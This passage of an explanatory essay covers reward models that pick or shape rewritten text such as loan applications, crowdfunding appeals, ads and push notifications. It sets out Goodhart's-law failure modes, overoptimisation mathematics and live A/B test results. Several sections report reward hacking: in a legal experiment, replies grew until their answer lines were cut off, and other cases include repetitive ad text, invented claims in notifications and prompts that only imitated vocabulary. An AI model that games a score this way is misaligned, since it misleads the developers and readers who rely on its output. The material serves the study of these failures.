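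In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulate both kinds of change. In one setting, 1,000 applicants apply for a loan from a lender with a simple scoring formula. Xie and colleagues assume that income and debt affect whether someone repays, but the number of property loans doesn't. Applicants who know the formula, and weigh each gain in score against the effort it takes, put most of their effort into increasing their number of property loans. Their average score rises by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their average qualification, the modelled chance of repaying, rises by only 0.001. In a law school setting, where applicants can change only their grades and admission test results, score and qualification both rise by 0.081, because Xie and colleagues assume that both features affect whether a student passes the bar exam.

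Xie and colleagues also had applicants follow advice from language models that weren't given the formula. In the loan setting, GPT-5's advice barely changed the average score or qualification. In a second version, the lender kept its simple formula while a more complex model determined who would really repay, and the same advice raised the average score by only 0.002 but qualification by 0.092. If real lending were like this simulation, a lender watching only the score would miss almost all of the improvement. A rewriter could have the same problem, because the reward model may not have learned to reward a change that helps readers.

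Whether an edit to a referral request counts as gaming can depend on the goal. Adding the useless phrase is gaming by any standard. Adding the engineer's six years in payments, if her draft left them out, gives readers a real reason to help her. A moving but irrelevant story could persuade more strangers to write "DM me" without making her any more likely to get an interview, so it might be an improvement if the goal is offers of help but gaming if the goal is interviews.

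### Crowdfunding for small businesses

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Unlock Crowdfunding Success for Small Businesses*, moved from predicting the success of real appeals to rewriting them. They collected 11,274 campaigns that American small businesses ran on GoFundMe, a donation site, during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. They trained a model on 168 features to predict whether a campaign would raise any money. It was right about 81.0% of later campaigns, compared with 59.3% for always guessing "yes", so it is a much stronger predictor than the one for Blind.

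One feature supplied 36% of the model's predictive gain. Ye and colleagues describe it as confirming that the campaign is for a small business, but their instructions to the language model that extracted it show that it depends on a hashtag. Every campaign in the data was for a small business, so donors probably learned little from the tag that they couldn't learn from the rest of the page. The predictor would be equally accurate under either of two explanations. Owners who understood the site well may have been more likely to add the tag, in which case it predicts success without causing it, like the useless phrase. Or the tag may have made campaigns easier to find, in which case any owner would gain by adding it.

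Ye and colleagues chose three features for their rewrites that nearly any owner could add truthfully: thanking donors, explaining why the need was urgent, and mentioning that GoFundMe would add $500 if the business raised $500. They didn't use the hashtag. GPT-4 added the three features to 500 descriptions that lacked them. The average predicted chance of raising money rose from 33.2% to 45.1%, and 92% of the descriptions scored higher.

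The 11.9% increase in the likelihood of financial support reported in the abstract is an increase of 11.9 percentage points in a model's prediction. Ye and colleagues had used the same model to find promising features. If it gives too much weight to gratitude because well-connected owners are also more polite, its scores for the rewrites will have the same error. None of the 168 features measures how many friends and customers an owner could ask for money, which probably matters a lot.

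It also isn't clear that the three additions caused the whole rise in the score. Together they account for about 1.3% of the model's predictive gain, with urgency at 0.04%. The frequency of "you" accounts for 2.7%, and a paragraph that thanks donors will usually contain "you" several times. Ye and colleagues found that the rise remained after they allowed for the extra length, but they may have raised the score partly through features they weren't trying to change.

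They then ran a survey, which is better evidence. They showed 263 people pairs of descriptions from 16 of the campaigns and asked which version they would rather support, and 83% preferred the rewrite to the original. As a control, GPT-4 also lengthened each original without adding information. The rewrite was preferred to this padded version by 82%, so readers did respond to the added content. But some of that content was a fact about money, the matching grant, which 30.5% of participants mentioned when they explained their choices. Participants also had to read both descriptions and didn't have to pay. On GoFundMe, a campaign can fail because nobody opens its page, and better wording further down the page won't help with that.

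### Rewriting medical appeals to test a correlation

*Building Persuasive Stories with Emotion Sequences* (Knight, Liu and Kornish, 2025) uses rewrites to check whether patterns in past data are causal.

Researchers sorted 14,114 medical appeals on GoFundMe by the main emotion in each half. Appeals that began with sadness and ended with caring raised about 23% more of their goal than others, after allowing for length, the size of the goal and time online. Appeals that were caring throughout, or that moved from sadness to a neutral tone, also did better. Those that moved from a neutral tone to fear raised about 65% less.

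Knight and colleagues suspected confounding. For instance, people who have good reason to expect failure may write more fearful endings. For each of the four sequences, they randomly picked ten appeals that lacked the sequence. Online participants rewrote these appeals to include it, starting from a ChatGPT draft and keeping the facts the same. Other participants then rated how moved they were from 1 to 10.

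| Change to the appeal | Money raised by past appeals like this | Average change in rating after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness, then caring | More | +0.70 |
| Caring throughout | More | +0.26 |
| Sadness, then neutral | More | +0.03 |
| Neutral, then fear | Less | +0.24 |
| Reworded with no emotional instruction | (not applicable) | −0.08 |

The benefit of moving from sadness to caring clearly held up. The benefit of ending on a neutral tone disappeared, and the harm from ending on fear became a probable gain. The two middling gains, 0.26 and 0.24, are weak on this question but clearer when raters said how likely they were to donate. The placebo in the last row suggests that ChatGPT's polish alone doesn't explain the gains. A reward model that had learned the patterns in the past appeals would have favoured a neutral ending, which had no benefit with raters, and penalised a fearful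 one, which they seemed to like.

Knight and colleagues take the reversal for fear as a sign of confounding, but it could also be due to chance. Only about 30 of the 14,114 appeals ended on fear, and even fewer of those began neutrally. The estimate for that sequence was barely statistically significant, and it was one of more than a dozen in the table.

The effect also depended on who did the rewriting. When participants worked without ChatGPT's draft, their attempts at sadness followed by caring lowered the rating by 0.58. Advice can be right about what moves readers and still fail because the writer can't carry it out. Pryzant and colleagues have to assume that this gap between intention and perception doesn't exist. ChatGPT working alone raised the ratings slightly more than the participants who edited its drafts did. But some of its rewrites added or dropped facts, and when Knight and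 colleagues excluded those, several of its gains were no longer statistically significant.

These results are ratings, not donations. Knight and colleagues chose their questions by checking, on 50 other appeals, that the appeals raters found more moving had also raised more money. That check found a correlation between appeals by different people, so raters could find a rewrite more moving without it raising more money.

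## Why choosing the highest score widens the gap

Suppose a rewriter produces 16 versions of the engineer's request and the system keeps the one with the highest score. That version is probably better than a typical one, but its score is probably too high. A version can rank first because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and in most cases both contribute.

The harder the system searches for a high-scoring rewrite, the more it overrates the one it picks. Whether the chosen rewrites also get worse depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

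### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail once people select on it.

*Regressional* failure means that winning texts tend to be scored too high. Scores are imperfect, so picking texts with high scores also picks texts with favourable errors. For example, an ad might beat 15 others because it contains the word "cosy", which appeared in a few past campaigns that did well by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, whatever measure a developer chooses.

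*Extremal* failure happens when selection reaches texts unlike the ones the model learned from. On Blind, 150-word requests might do better than 30-word requests because they contain more detail. A reward model could learn from this that longer is better and give a very high score to a 900-word request that hardly anyone would read. The model may have fitted a straight line to a curve, or conditions may change past a certain length, for instance if the app hides everything after the first few lines.

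*Causal* failure happens when the rewriter adds something that accompanied success without causing it, such as a useless phrase. This raises the score without making the text more likely to succeed.

*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own goals. A company that sells a rewriting tool could post requests containing its favourite phrase and have its staff reply "DM me". A reward model trained on those posts would give higher scores to text containing the phrase. Similarly, if a platform paid users for each offer they made, some would make offers to people they had no intention of referring.

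### Selection when the errors are random

Regressional failure is simple enough to calculate. Let $V$ be a text's true value, measured in standard deviations from the average version, and let the score $U$ be the true value plus an error $X$:

$$U = V + X$$

Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0, and that $V$ has a variance of 1 and $X$ a variance of $s^2$. The score then has a variance of $1+s^2$, and its covariance with $V$ is 1. It follows that the quantity $V - U/(1+s^2)$ has a covariance of zero with $U$. For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so this quantity averages 0 whatever the score is. Therefore

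$$E[V \mid U=u] = \frac{u}{1+s^2}$$

If $s^2$ is 3, a text that scores 4 has an expected true value of 1 and an expected error of 3. The correlation between score and true value is $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, or 0.5. A reward model with that correlation picks the better of two random texts two times out of three, roughly as often as Nextdoor's model was right about subject lines.

The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores here have a standard deviation of 2, so the highest of 16 is 3.53 on average. Its average true value is a quarter of that, or 0.88.

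| Versions generated | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 |

The gap between the winner's score and its true value grows from 2.65 with 16 versions to 4.86 with 1,000. The true value rises too, so choosing from more versions still improves the result here. With a perfect reward model, the winner of 16 would have had a true value of 1.77, so this model achieves half of the possible gain.

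*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The regression to the mean in the Blind results is the same process.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, says that regressional failure seems to be the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. In this example, the correction is to divide every score by 4. This makes the winner's score an unbiased forecast, but the same version still wins, so the true gain is no larger. A calibrated score already includes the correction, as long as the text resembles the texts the model learned from.

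### When more selection makes the result worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a system is optimized for a higher score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare pairs of answers written by a language model, then trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they selected answers, or trained the language model, for high proxy scores and checked the gold scores of the results.

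They measured optimisation pressure by KL divergence, which has an exact formula for best-of-n. Rank all the texts a rewriter might produce by score, and let $u$ be the share of them that a given text beats. Keeping the best of $n$ makes a text at position $u$ exactly $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio among the winners. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ among winners, it comes to

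$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this is $2.773 - 0.9375$, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). It grows slowly, reaching only about 10 nats for 60,000 versions. The ratio is never more than $n$, so best-of-16 can make a text at most 16 times as likely as it was, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

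Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ is how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, choosing from 16 versions gains 0.99, which is most of the maximum gain of 1.25. Reaching that maximum takes about 1,400 versions, and with 60,000 the gain falls to 1.16.

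Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 versions, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on more comparisons also did better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization against the proxy than a smaller one did, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

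In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL figure from one method is a poor guide to the other. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Random error like that in the previous example can't explain the fall, because with such error the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

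The gold model is itself a model, so at best it corresponds to the recorded outcome, such as an offer on Blind. The experiment leaves out any further gap between the recorded outcome and the intended one, and Gao and colleagues name this omission as its main limitation.

### Rare but enormous errors

In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score, so that the rewriter pays a penalty for moving away from its original style. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*. This means that very large errors, though rare, are much more common than in a normal distribution. (Formally, the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.)

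Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. An error above 1,000 then occurs in one text in a billion. Training could change the rewriter so that it produces such texts 1% of the time and otherwise writes as before. This would raise the average score by at least about 10. The KL divergence from the original rewriter would be about 0.15 nats, which is less than the divergence from choosing the better of two versions.

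If the rewriter instead produces texts with errors above a million, one text in 100,000 is enough for the same rise of 10, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all of the rewriter's texts are the same as before, and the few new ones score highly because of error. The average score can rise without limit while the average true value stays the same, and the penalty is too small to prevent it. This wouldn't work if the errors were normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 1, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of texts would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

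Heavy-tailed errors also make choosing the highest score unreliable. *On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, score and true value are negatively correlated among the top scores.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty is enough if the errors and the true values are independent and both have light tails, the scores vary continuously, and true value has no upper limit. Loosening the penalty then raises the true value without limit.

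The assumption most likely to be false is that the model's errors are independent of the text's quality. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post on the same mathematics, points out that with independent errors, choosing the highest score never does worse than picking a text at random. If the errors depend on quality, it can do worse, even when they average zero at every level of quality.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how errors that depend on true value can cause trouble even when none are heavy-tailed. In it, a reward model scores very good and very bad texts perfectly but is erratic about middling ones. True value is normal with a variance of 1. Texts within one standard deviation of the average get a normal error with a variance of 4, and all others get no error. These numbers imply that texts scoring above 1 have an average true value of 0.74, while those scoring above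 3 average 0.34. The average falls because only one text in 740 has a true value above 3, while about one in 20 is a middling text that scores above 3 by mistake.

This is probably closer to what happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with very high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of replies would have taken more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They therefore suspect that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment came from errors that depended on the text. The evidence is limited, since they tested only two models and couldn't search every possible string.

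Chu and Huang's score is a probability, so its error can never exceed 1, and the failure caused by heavy-tailed errors can't happen on Blind. Meta's Bradley-Terry scores have no such bound. But bounding a score doesn't prevent errors that depend on the text, so a model can still give its highest probabilities to mediocre requests.

### The fall is common but not inevitable

A reward model that overrates every text by the same amount still picks the best version, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Errors do harm when they favour some texts over others, especially when they favour the texts that selection is likely to reach.

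Khalaf and colleagues write in their abstract that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but their theorem is weaker. Under its conditions, the true value changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It could therefore rise and then fall, but it could also only rise, only fall, or fall and then rise.

One of their experiments shows how small the faulty region can be. They collected 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a score that was exact for most of them, but among the top scorers a higher score meant a lower true value. Even when this affected just the top 5%, plain best-of-n did clearly worse than a more cautious rule once there were about 50 or more versions to choose from. The chance that the winner comes from the top 5% is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 5% for one version, 56% for 16 and 92% for 50. A reward model like this would do extremely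 well on an ordinary accuracy test, because only one text in 20 there comes from the faulty region.

Khalaf and colleagues also trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and again saw the true reward rise and then fall in some runs. As in the 2022 experiment, another model supplied the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids that weakness by using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Accuracy still rose and then fell as standard best-of-n chose from more answers. The paper's working explanation is that a larger pool contains more answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

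Editing a prompt can cause the same problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case where one prompt change raised the measured match between a model's explanations and the desired ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had only imitated the vocabulary of the desired explanations and was no more precise at identifying defects. The case is relevant to Chu and Huang's fuller workflow, which also changes the prompt but not the language model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds overoptimisation both when developers train a model and when they only select among its outputs.

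Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a developer can usefully go with a given amount of data. They consider texts whose true values are independent and normal, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that

$$\text{gain in true value} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

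where $p$ is the share of all possible texts that suit a given prompt. For best-of-16, $K$ is 1.84 and the ceiling is 1.92 standard deviations. A perfect reward model would gain 1.77, so the ceiling is fairly tight.

Once $K$ exceeds the other term in the formula, $\log(1+2pM)$, searching harder can't raise the ceiling, and the developer risks overoptimisation. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. If Meta collected ten times its 7 million pairs, the ceiling would rise by about 7% if $p$ is 1, or 11% if $p$ is one in a thousand.

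Aouad and colleagues checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the number of versions, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. This number grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, far more slowly than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. They didn't use human judgements or train a language model on the scores, but the results are still a good reason for a developer with a small dataset to choose from fewer versions.

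### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. They wrote the reward by hand as a weighted sum of three surface features of a reply: the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. The model was instructed to end each reply with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

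During training, the reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.500, no better than guessing, to 0.072.

Almost all of this fall came from missing answers. Before training, 90.0% of replies had a usable answer line, but afterwards only 10.9% did. Of the roughly 35 replies that still had one, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training, but this sample is too small to show whether the model's legal reasoning had changed.

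The likely cause is a length limit. Replies could be at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. The average reply grew from 107 words to 193, and most replies reached the limit. The answer line came last, so it was cut off. This is an extremal failure with a sharp boundary, because extra length didn't harm the answer line until the reply reached the limit. An ad could fail in the same way if its rewriter favoured long texts and the platform cut off the end, where the shop's address was.

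Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention but acknowledge they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or ran out of space. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help settle this. They ran the experiment once, with one model. A small KL penalty during training didn't prevent the collapse.

They had also designed a second score to detect replies that were lawyerly in style but lacked substance. It used the same three features and depended mostly on length, so after training nearly every reply scored close to the maximum. The score no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

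Because Sahoo and Shenk wrote the reward by hand, their result doesn't show how often a reward model trained on real outcomes would make such a mistake. A trained model could learn that replies without an answer fail, but only if its data included such replies. Chu and Huang's data probably has a similar gap, because nearly every post their reward model learned from asks for a referral. If a rewriter left out the request, the model would have little basis for lowering the score.

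## What happened when scores met real readers

Unlike Sahoo and Shenk, engineers at Nextdoor, Meta and the Chinese companies Kuaishou and Baidu trained reward models on their own users' behaviour. They used the models' scores to choose or shape text, then measured how real users responded, mostly in A/B tests, which randomly assign each person to one of two versions and compare the results.

### Choosing between two subject lines

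For years, Nextdoor used the first few words of a post as the subject line of its emails. In 2023 its engineers tried having ChatGPT write the line instead, and clicks fell. For one post, the original line was "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", which is more informative but drew 56% as many clicks. Zeng and colleagues think ChatGPT's line looked like marketing.

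Before training their reward model, the researchers dropped posts with fewer than 300 emails and posts where the two subject lines' click rates were within 10% of each other. This left about 50,000 examples, and some of the labels are probably still due to chance. In one published example, ChatGPT's line is labeled the winner even though both lines read "Mike's Carwash scratched my car".

Zeng and colleagues then measured sessions, or visits to Nextdoor, compared with always sending the plain line.

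| Subject line that users received | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's, written from scratch | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT's, extracted from the post | −2.8% |
| The plain line or ChatGPT's extracted line, whichever scored higher | +1% |

The last version also raised weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%.

The reward model produced a net gain by picking ChatGPT's line only occasionally. ChatGPT's line did better in about 40% of the examples, or 400 posts in every 1,000. The model picks it for 148 of those 400, a *recall* of 0.37. It also wrongly picks it for another 73 posts, so 67% of its picks are correct, a *precision* of 0.67. The net gain is 75 posts. Always using ChatGPT's line would improve 400 posts and harm 600, a net loss of 200.

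If every win and loss matters equally, and a net loss of 200 posts lowers sessions by 2.8%, a net gain of 75 should raise them by about 1%, which is the rise Nextdoor measured. Such a close match must be partly luck, because the examples came from tests of several different prompts. But it suggests that accuracy on past data predicted live results fairly well when the system only had to choose between two lines.

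Nextdoor's later experiments also suggest that ChatGPT alone wasn't enough. In *Large Language Models for Social Networks*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe push notifications that ChatGPT wrote with no reward model to check them. Users opened these 6% to 14% less often than notifications made from the start of the post. ChatGPT also rewrote a paragraph in an email inviting people to join Nextdoor, and human editors revised it, but no more people accepted the invitation.

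### Choosing among five

Nextdoor also had ChatGPT write several lines for each post to give the reward model more to choose from. On average, the best of two scored 1.18 times as high as a single line, and the best of five 1.42 times. Before testing this on users, Zeng and colleagues warned that they didn't know how much of the higher score would turn into real engagement. The live test showed no promising further gain over the choice between two lines.

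They suggest that noise may have hidden an improvement. Nextdoor normally stores ChatGPT's line for a post and reuses it for every group in an experiment. It hadn't set this up for the best-of-n test, so two groups could receive different ChatGPT lines for the same post, which adds chance differences between them. This explanation is plausible, especially since the whole system had gained only 1% and any further gain was likely to be smaller.

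Another explanation, based on Goodhart's law, is that part of the higher score was error. The reward model was also trained only on pairs of one plain line and one ChatGPT line, so its 66.85% accuracy isn't evidence that it can rank five ChatGPT lines. Zeng and colleagues found that it struggled when two lines were very similar, as five answers to the same prompt often are.

A simpler explanation may be that the reward model had only weaker lines to choose from. As Zeng and colleagues describe the test, ChatGPT wrote all five candidates, so the plain line may not have been among them. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right. Repeating the test with stored lines, and always including the plain one, would help settle this.

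The engineers also tried training a small GPT-3 model to write the lines that users had preferred. The GPT-3 lines scored at least as high as the plain ones on the reward model in 84% of test cases, compared with 45% for ChatGPT's lines. But in 72% of those GPT-3 cases, the line was an exact copy of the plain one. The average score rose by only 0.4%, and Nextdoor kept ChatGPT.

### Push notifications at Kuaishou

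In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a clear gain from a more recent system, which writes notifications about videos for Kuaishou, a short-video app. An 8-billion-parameter language model writes candidates in several styles, such as suspense or practical advice. A small reward model picks the best one and compares it with the notification from Kuaishou's older system, which uses a much larger language model.

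The reward model learned from live tests of different notifications for the same video, and it picks the notification with the higher click rate 73.6% of the time. In production, the new text replaced 85% of the older system's notifications by volume, and the click rate on that group rose by 14.1%. Across the wider pool, which includes notifications that people wrote, the click rate rose by 4.0%. The number of daily users rose by 0.067%. Kuaishou had changed both the writer and the method of selection, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the reward model.

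Bie and colleagues also compared two sizes of reward model. The larger was slightly more accurate on past data, at 73.8%, but they kept the smaller one because it did better with live traffic. The difference of 0.2 points was probably too small to justify choosing either.

Bie and colleagues also explored training the writer on the score, but decided not to use this training for now. People click more when a notification names a celebrity or gives a specific number, and the reward model learns this. Choosing among finished texts can favour those with names and numbers, but training can lead the writer to add them to every notification, even when they aren't in the video. The team considered the resulting false claims unacceptable.

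### Fifty advertisements in one test

Most of these studies report an average effect, which doesn't show how well the score ranked individual texts. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few that do. It describes a system at Meta that starts with an ad written by a person and has a language model produce five variants. A reward model, trained on the same advertiser's past experiments, ranks them. The language model then receives the ranked list and writes five more, intended to beat the top-ranked ad. The reward model ranks all ten, and the top one goes to a human reviewer. The system repeats this many times to build a set of ads for a live test.

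The main test had 10 human-written ads and 40 machine-written ones. The ad with the highest score finished 43rd out of 50.

But the top six ads in the test were all machine-written, and the best of them got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written one. In two further experiments, the leads were 46.7% and 36.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reward model doesn't need to pick the winner, as long as it helps produce a set that contains one.

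They also point out that the 30 highest-scoring ads included five of the six that beat every human-written ad. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because 30 ads picked at random from the 50 would include at least five of those six about 22% of the time. All 40 machine-written ads had also been through the reward model, so the test has no ads that the same language model wrote without it. The test shows that the whole process produced some excellent ads, but not how much the reward model contributed.

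The lead may also be partly due to the larger number of machine-written ads. With 40 of them and 10 human-written ones, the best ad would be machine-written four times in five even if the two kinds were equally good. Leads of 36% to 47% in three experiments are still too large to dismiss, but a fairer comparison would include 40 human-written ads.

### Training the rewriter on clicks

For Facebook ads, Meta had already gone further and trained the rewriter itself. Jiang and colleagues started from a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that had learned to imitate good examples of rewritten ads. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the average value of

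$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the new text and $r(x,y)$ is its score. The second term is the usual KL penalty, and the last one penalises long texts. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalties. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.02 and two texts have the same KL penalty. After the length penalty, a 60-token text that scores 2.4 is left with 1.2, and a 40-token text that scores 2.2 is left with 1.4, so training favours the shorter one. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the rewriter tended to write too much.

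The penalties didn't prevent overoptimisation. The score kept rising, but after a certain point in training the text became repetitive or irrelevant to the ad. Jiang and colleagues therefore saved copies of the rewriter during training and chose one from before the decline. They checked the copies with a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small set of human judgements.

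The second reward model can catch errors the first one learned from chance patterns in its own data. But both models will probably share any error that comes from how advertisers write, such as overrating exclamation marks. The human judges can notice irrelevant text, although they can't easily tell which of two sensible ads will get more clicks.

Jiang and colleagues tested the chosen version for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half got the new rewriter, and the rest got the one that only imitated good examples. Advertisers with the new rewriter had a 6.7% higher click rate (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%.

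The size of this effect is uncertain. The reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. A simpler comparison, which divides each group's total clicks by its total views without adjusting for the advertisers' past performance, gives a rise of 13%. Both methods show an improvement, but it could be barely noticeable or very valuable.

The test compared two rewriters, so it doesn't show that machine-written ads outperform those that advertisers write themselves. Advertisers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Those with the new rewriter created 18.5% more variations, though not more ads. Meta's software shows people the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may come from having more of them. Advertisers also filtered the suggestions, since an irrelevant one could run only if an advertiser selected it.

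The gain is also in clicks, which Jiang and colleagues call a proxy for purchases. The published results don't include sales.

### How a weak predictor can produce a gain

Meta's reward model picked the better of two ads only about 57% of the time. It can still raise the average because small advantages add up over many texts. If two ads have click rates that differ by $\Delta$, and a model picks the better one with probability $p$, the average gain over a coin toss is

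$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\Delta$$

Suppose the click rates are 3.0% and 3.3%. With $p$ at 0.57, the gain is 0.021 percentage points, or about 0.7% in relative terms. A perfect model would gain 0.15 points, so this one achieves 14% of the possible gain. That is useful to a company with millions of ads, though the model picks the worse version of an ad 43% of the time.

Training can improve text more than a single comparison can, because it repeatedly makes high-scoring text more likely. Under the assumptions of the earlier example with normally distributed errors, 57% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between score and true value. If training raised the average score by two standard deviations, the average true value would rise by 0.44 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of click rates among versions of an ad is 10% of the average (an invented figure), the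 average click rate would rise by about 4.4%. This calculation only works while the relationship between score and true value holds, and the repetitive text shows that it eventually stopped holding.

The 57% figure probably also understates how useful the model is, because some of the recorded winners won by chance and because errors tend to be more common where they matter less. At Kuaishou, accuracy was about 70% for the quarter of notification pairs with the closest click rates, where a wrong choice loses very few clicks, and 79% for the quarter that differed most.

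### Rewarding more than the outcome

Two newer systems train on several rewards at once. In one of them, *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), Baidu trains an ad-writing model on predicted conversions instead of clicks. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase, so it is closer to the intended outcome than a click is. In a live test, the share of views that led to a click and then a conversion rose by 9.19% relative to Baidu's existing system.

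The writer also gets rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and suitable length, and penalties for exaggerated or misleading claims. Wang and colleagues add a penalty for repetition because models trained this way often settle on a few high-scoring phrases. They find the most frequent sequences of two to ten tokens across the generated ads and subtract points each time an ad uses one. Scoring each ad separately would miss this repetition, because an ad that begins "Don't miss out" may look fine alone even though users get tired of the phrase when every ad contains it.

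*R^3* (2026) describes a system that edits ads to comply with an advertising platform's rules. When its developers rewarded it only for compliance, the ads complied, but the system changed far more than it needed to. Adding a reward for making few edits reduced this. In a three-day live test, advertisers adopted the full system's edits 21% more often than those of a model trained only on examples. Adoption doesn't show whether customers responded better to the ads.

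### A chatbot trained on hearts

Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, at different strengths on a score that predicts behaviour well. The chatbot writes replies and doesn't revise people's text, but the experiment shows what can happen when a company trains harder on such a score.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction, to a chatbot's reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one, so they made loved replies 10% of the million training examples to give the model enough to learn from. On later conversations, its AUROC was 0.85. This may partly reflect the conversation rather than the reply, because the model's input also includes what the user wrote and up to ten earlier turns, and a friendly chat may attract hearts whatever the chatbot replies.

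They then checked whether the model could predict the effect of an update. For each of ten past versions of the chatbot, they averaged the model's scores for replies to the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful.

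Averaging helps explain why the model predicts updates so well. If its errors on individual replies are independent, averaging over 10,000 replies makes the typical error 100 times smaller. But averaging doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction, such as scoring every farewell too high. Meta also hadn't trained any of the ten versions directly on hearts, so they had no particular tendency to exploit such errors.

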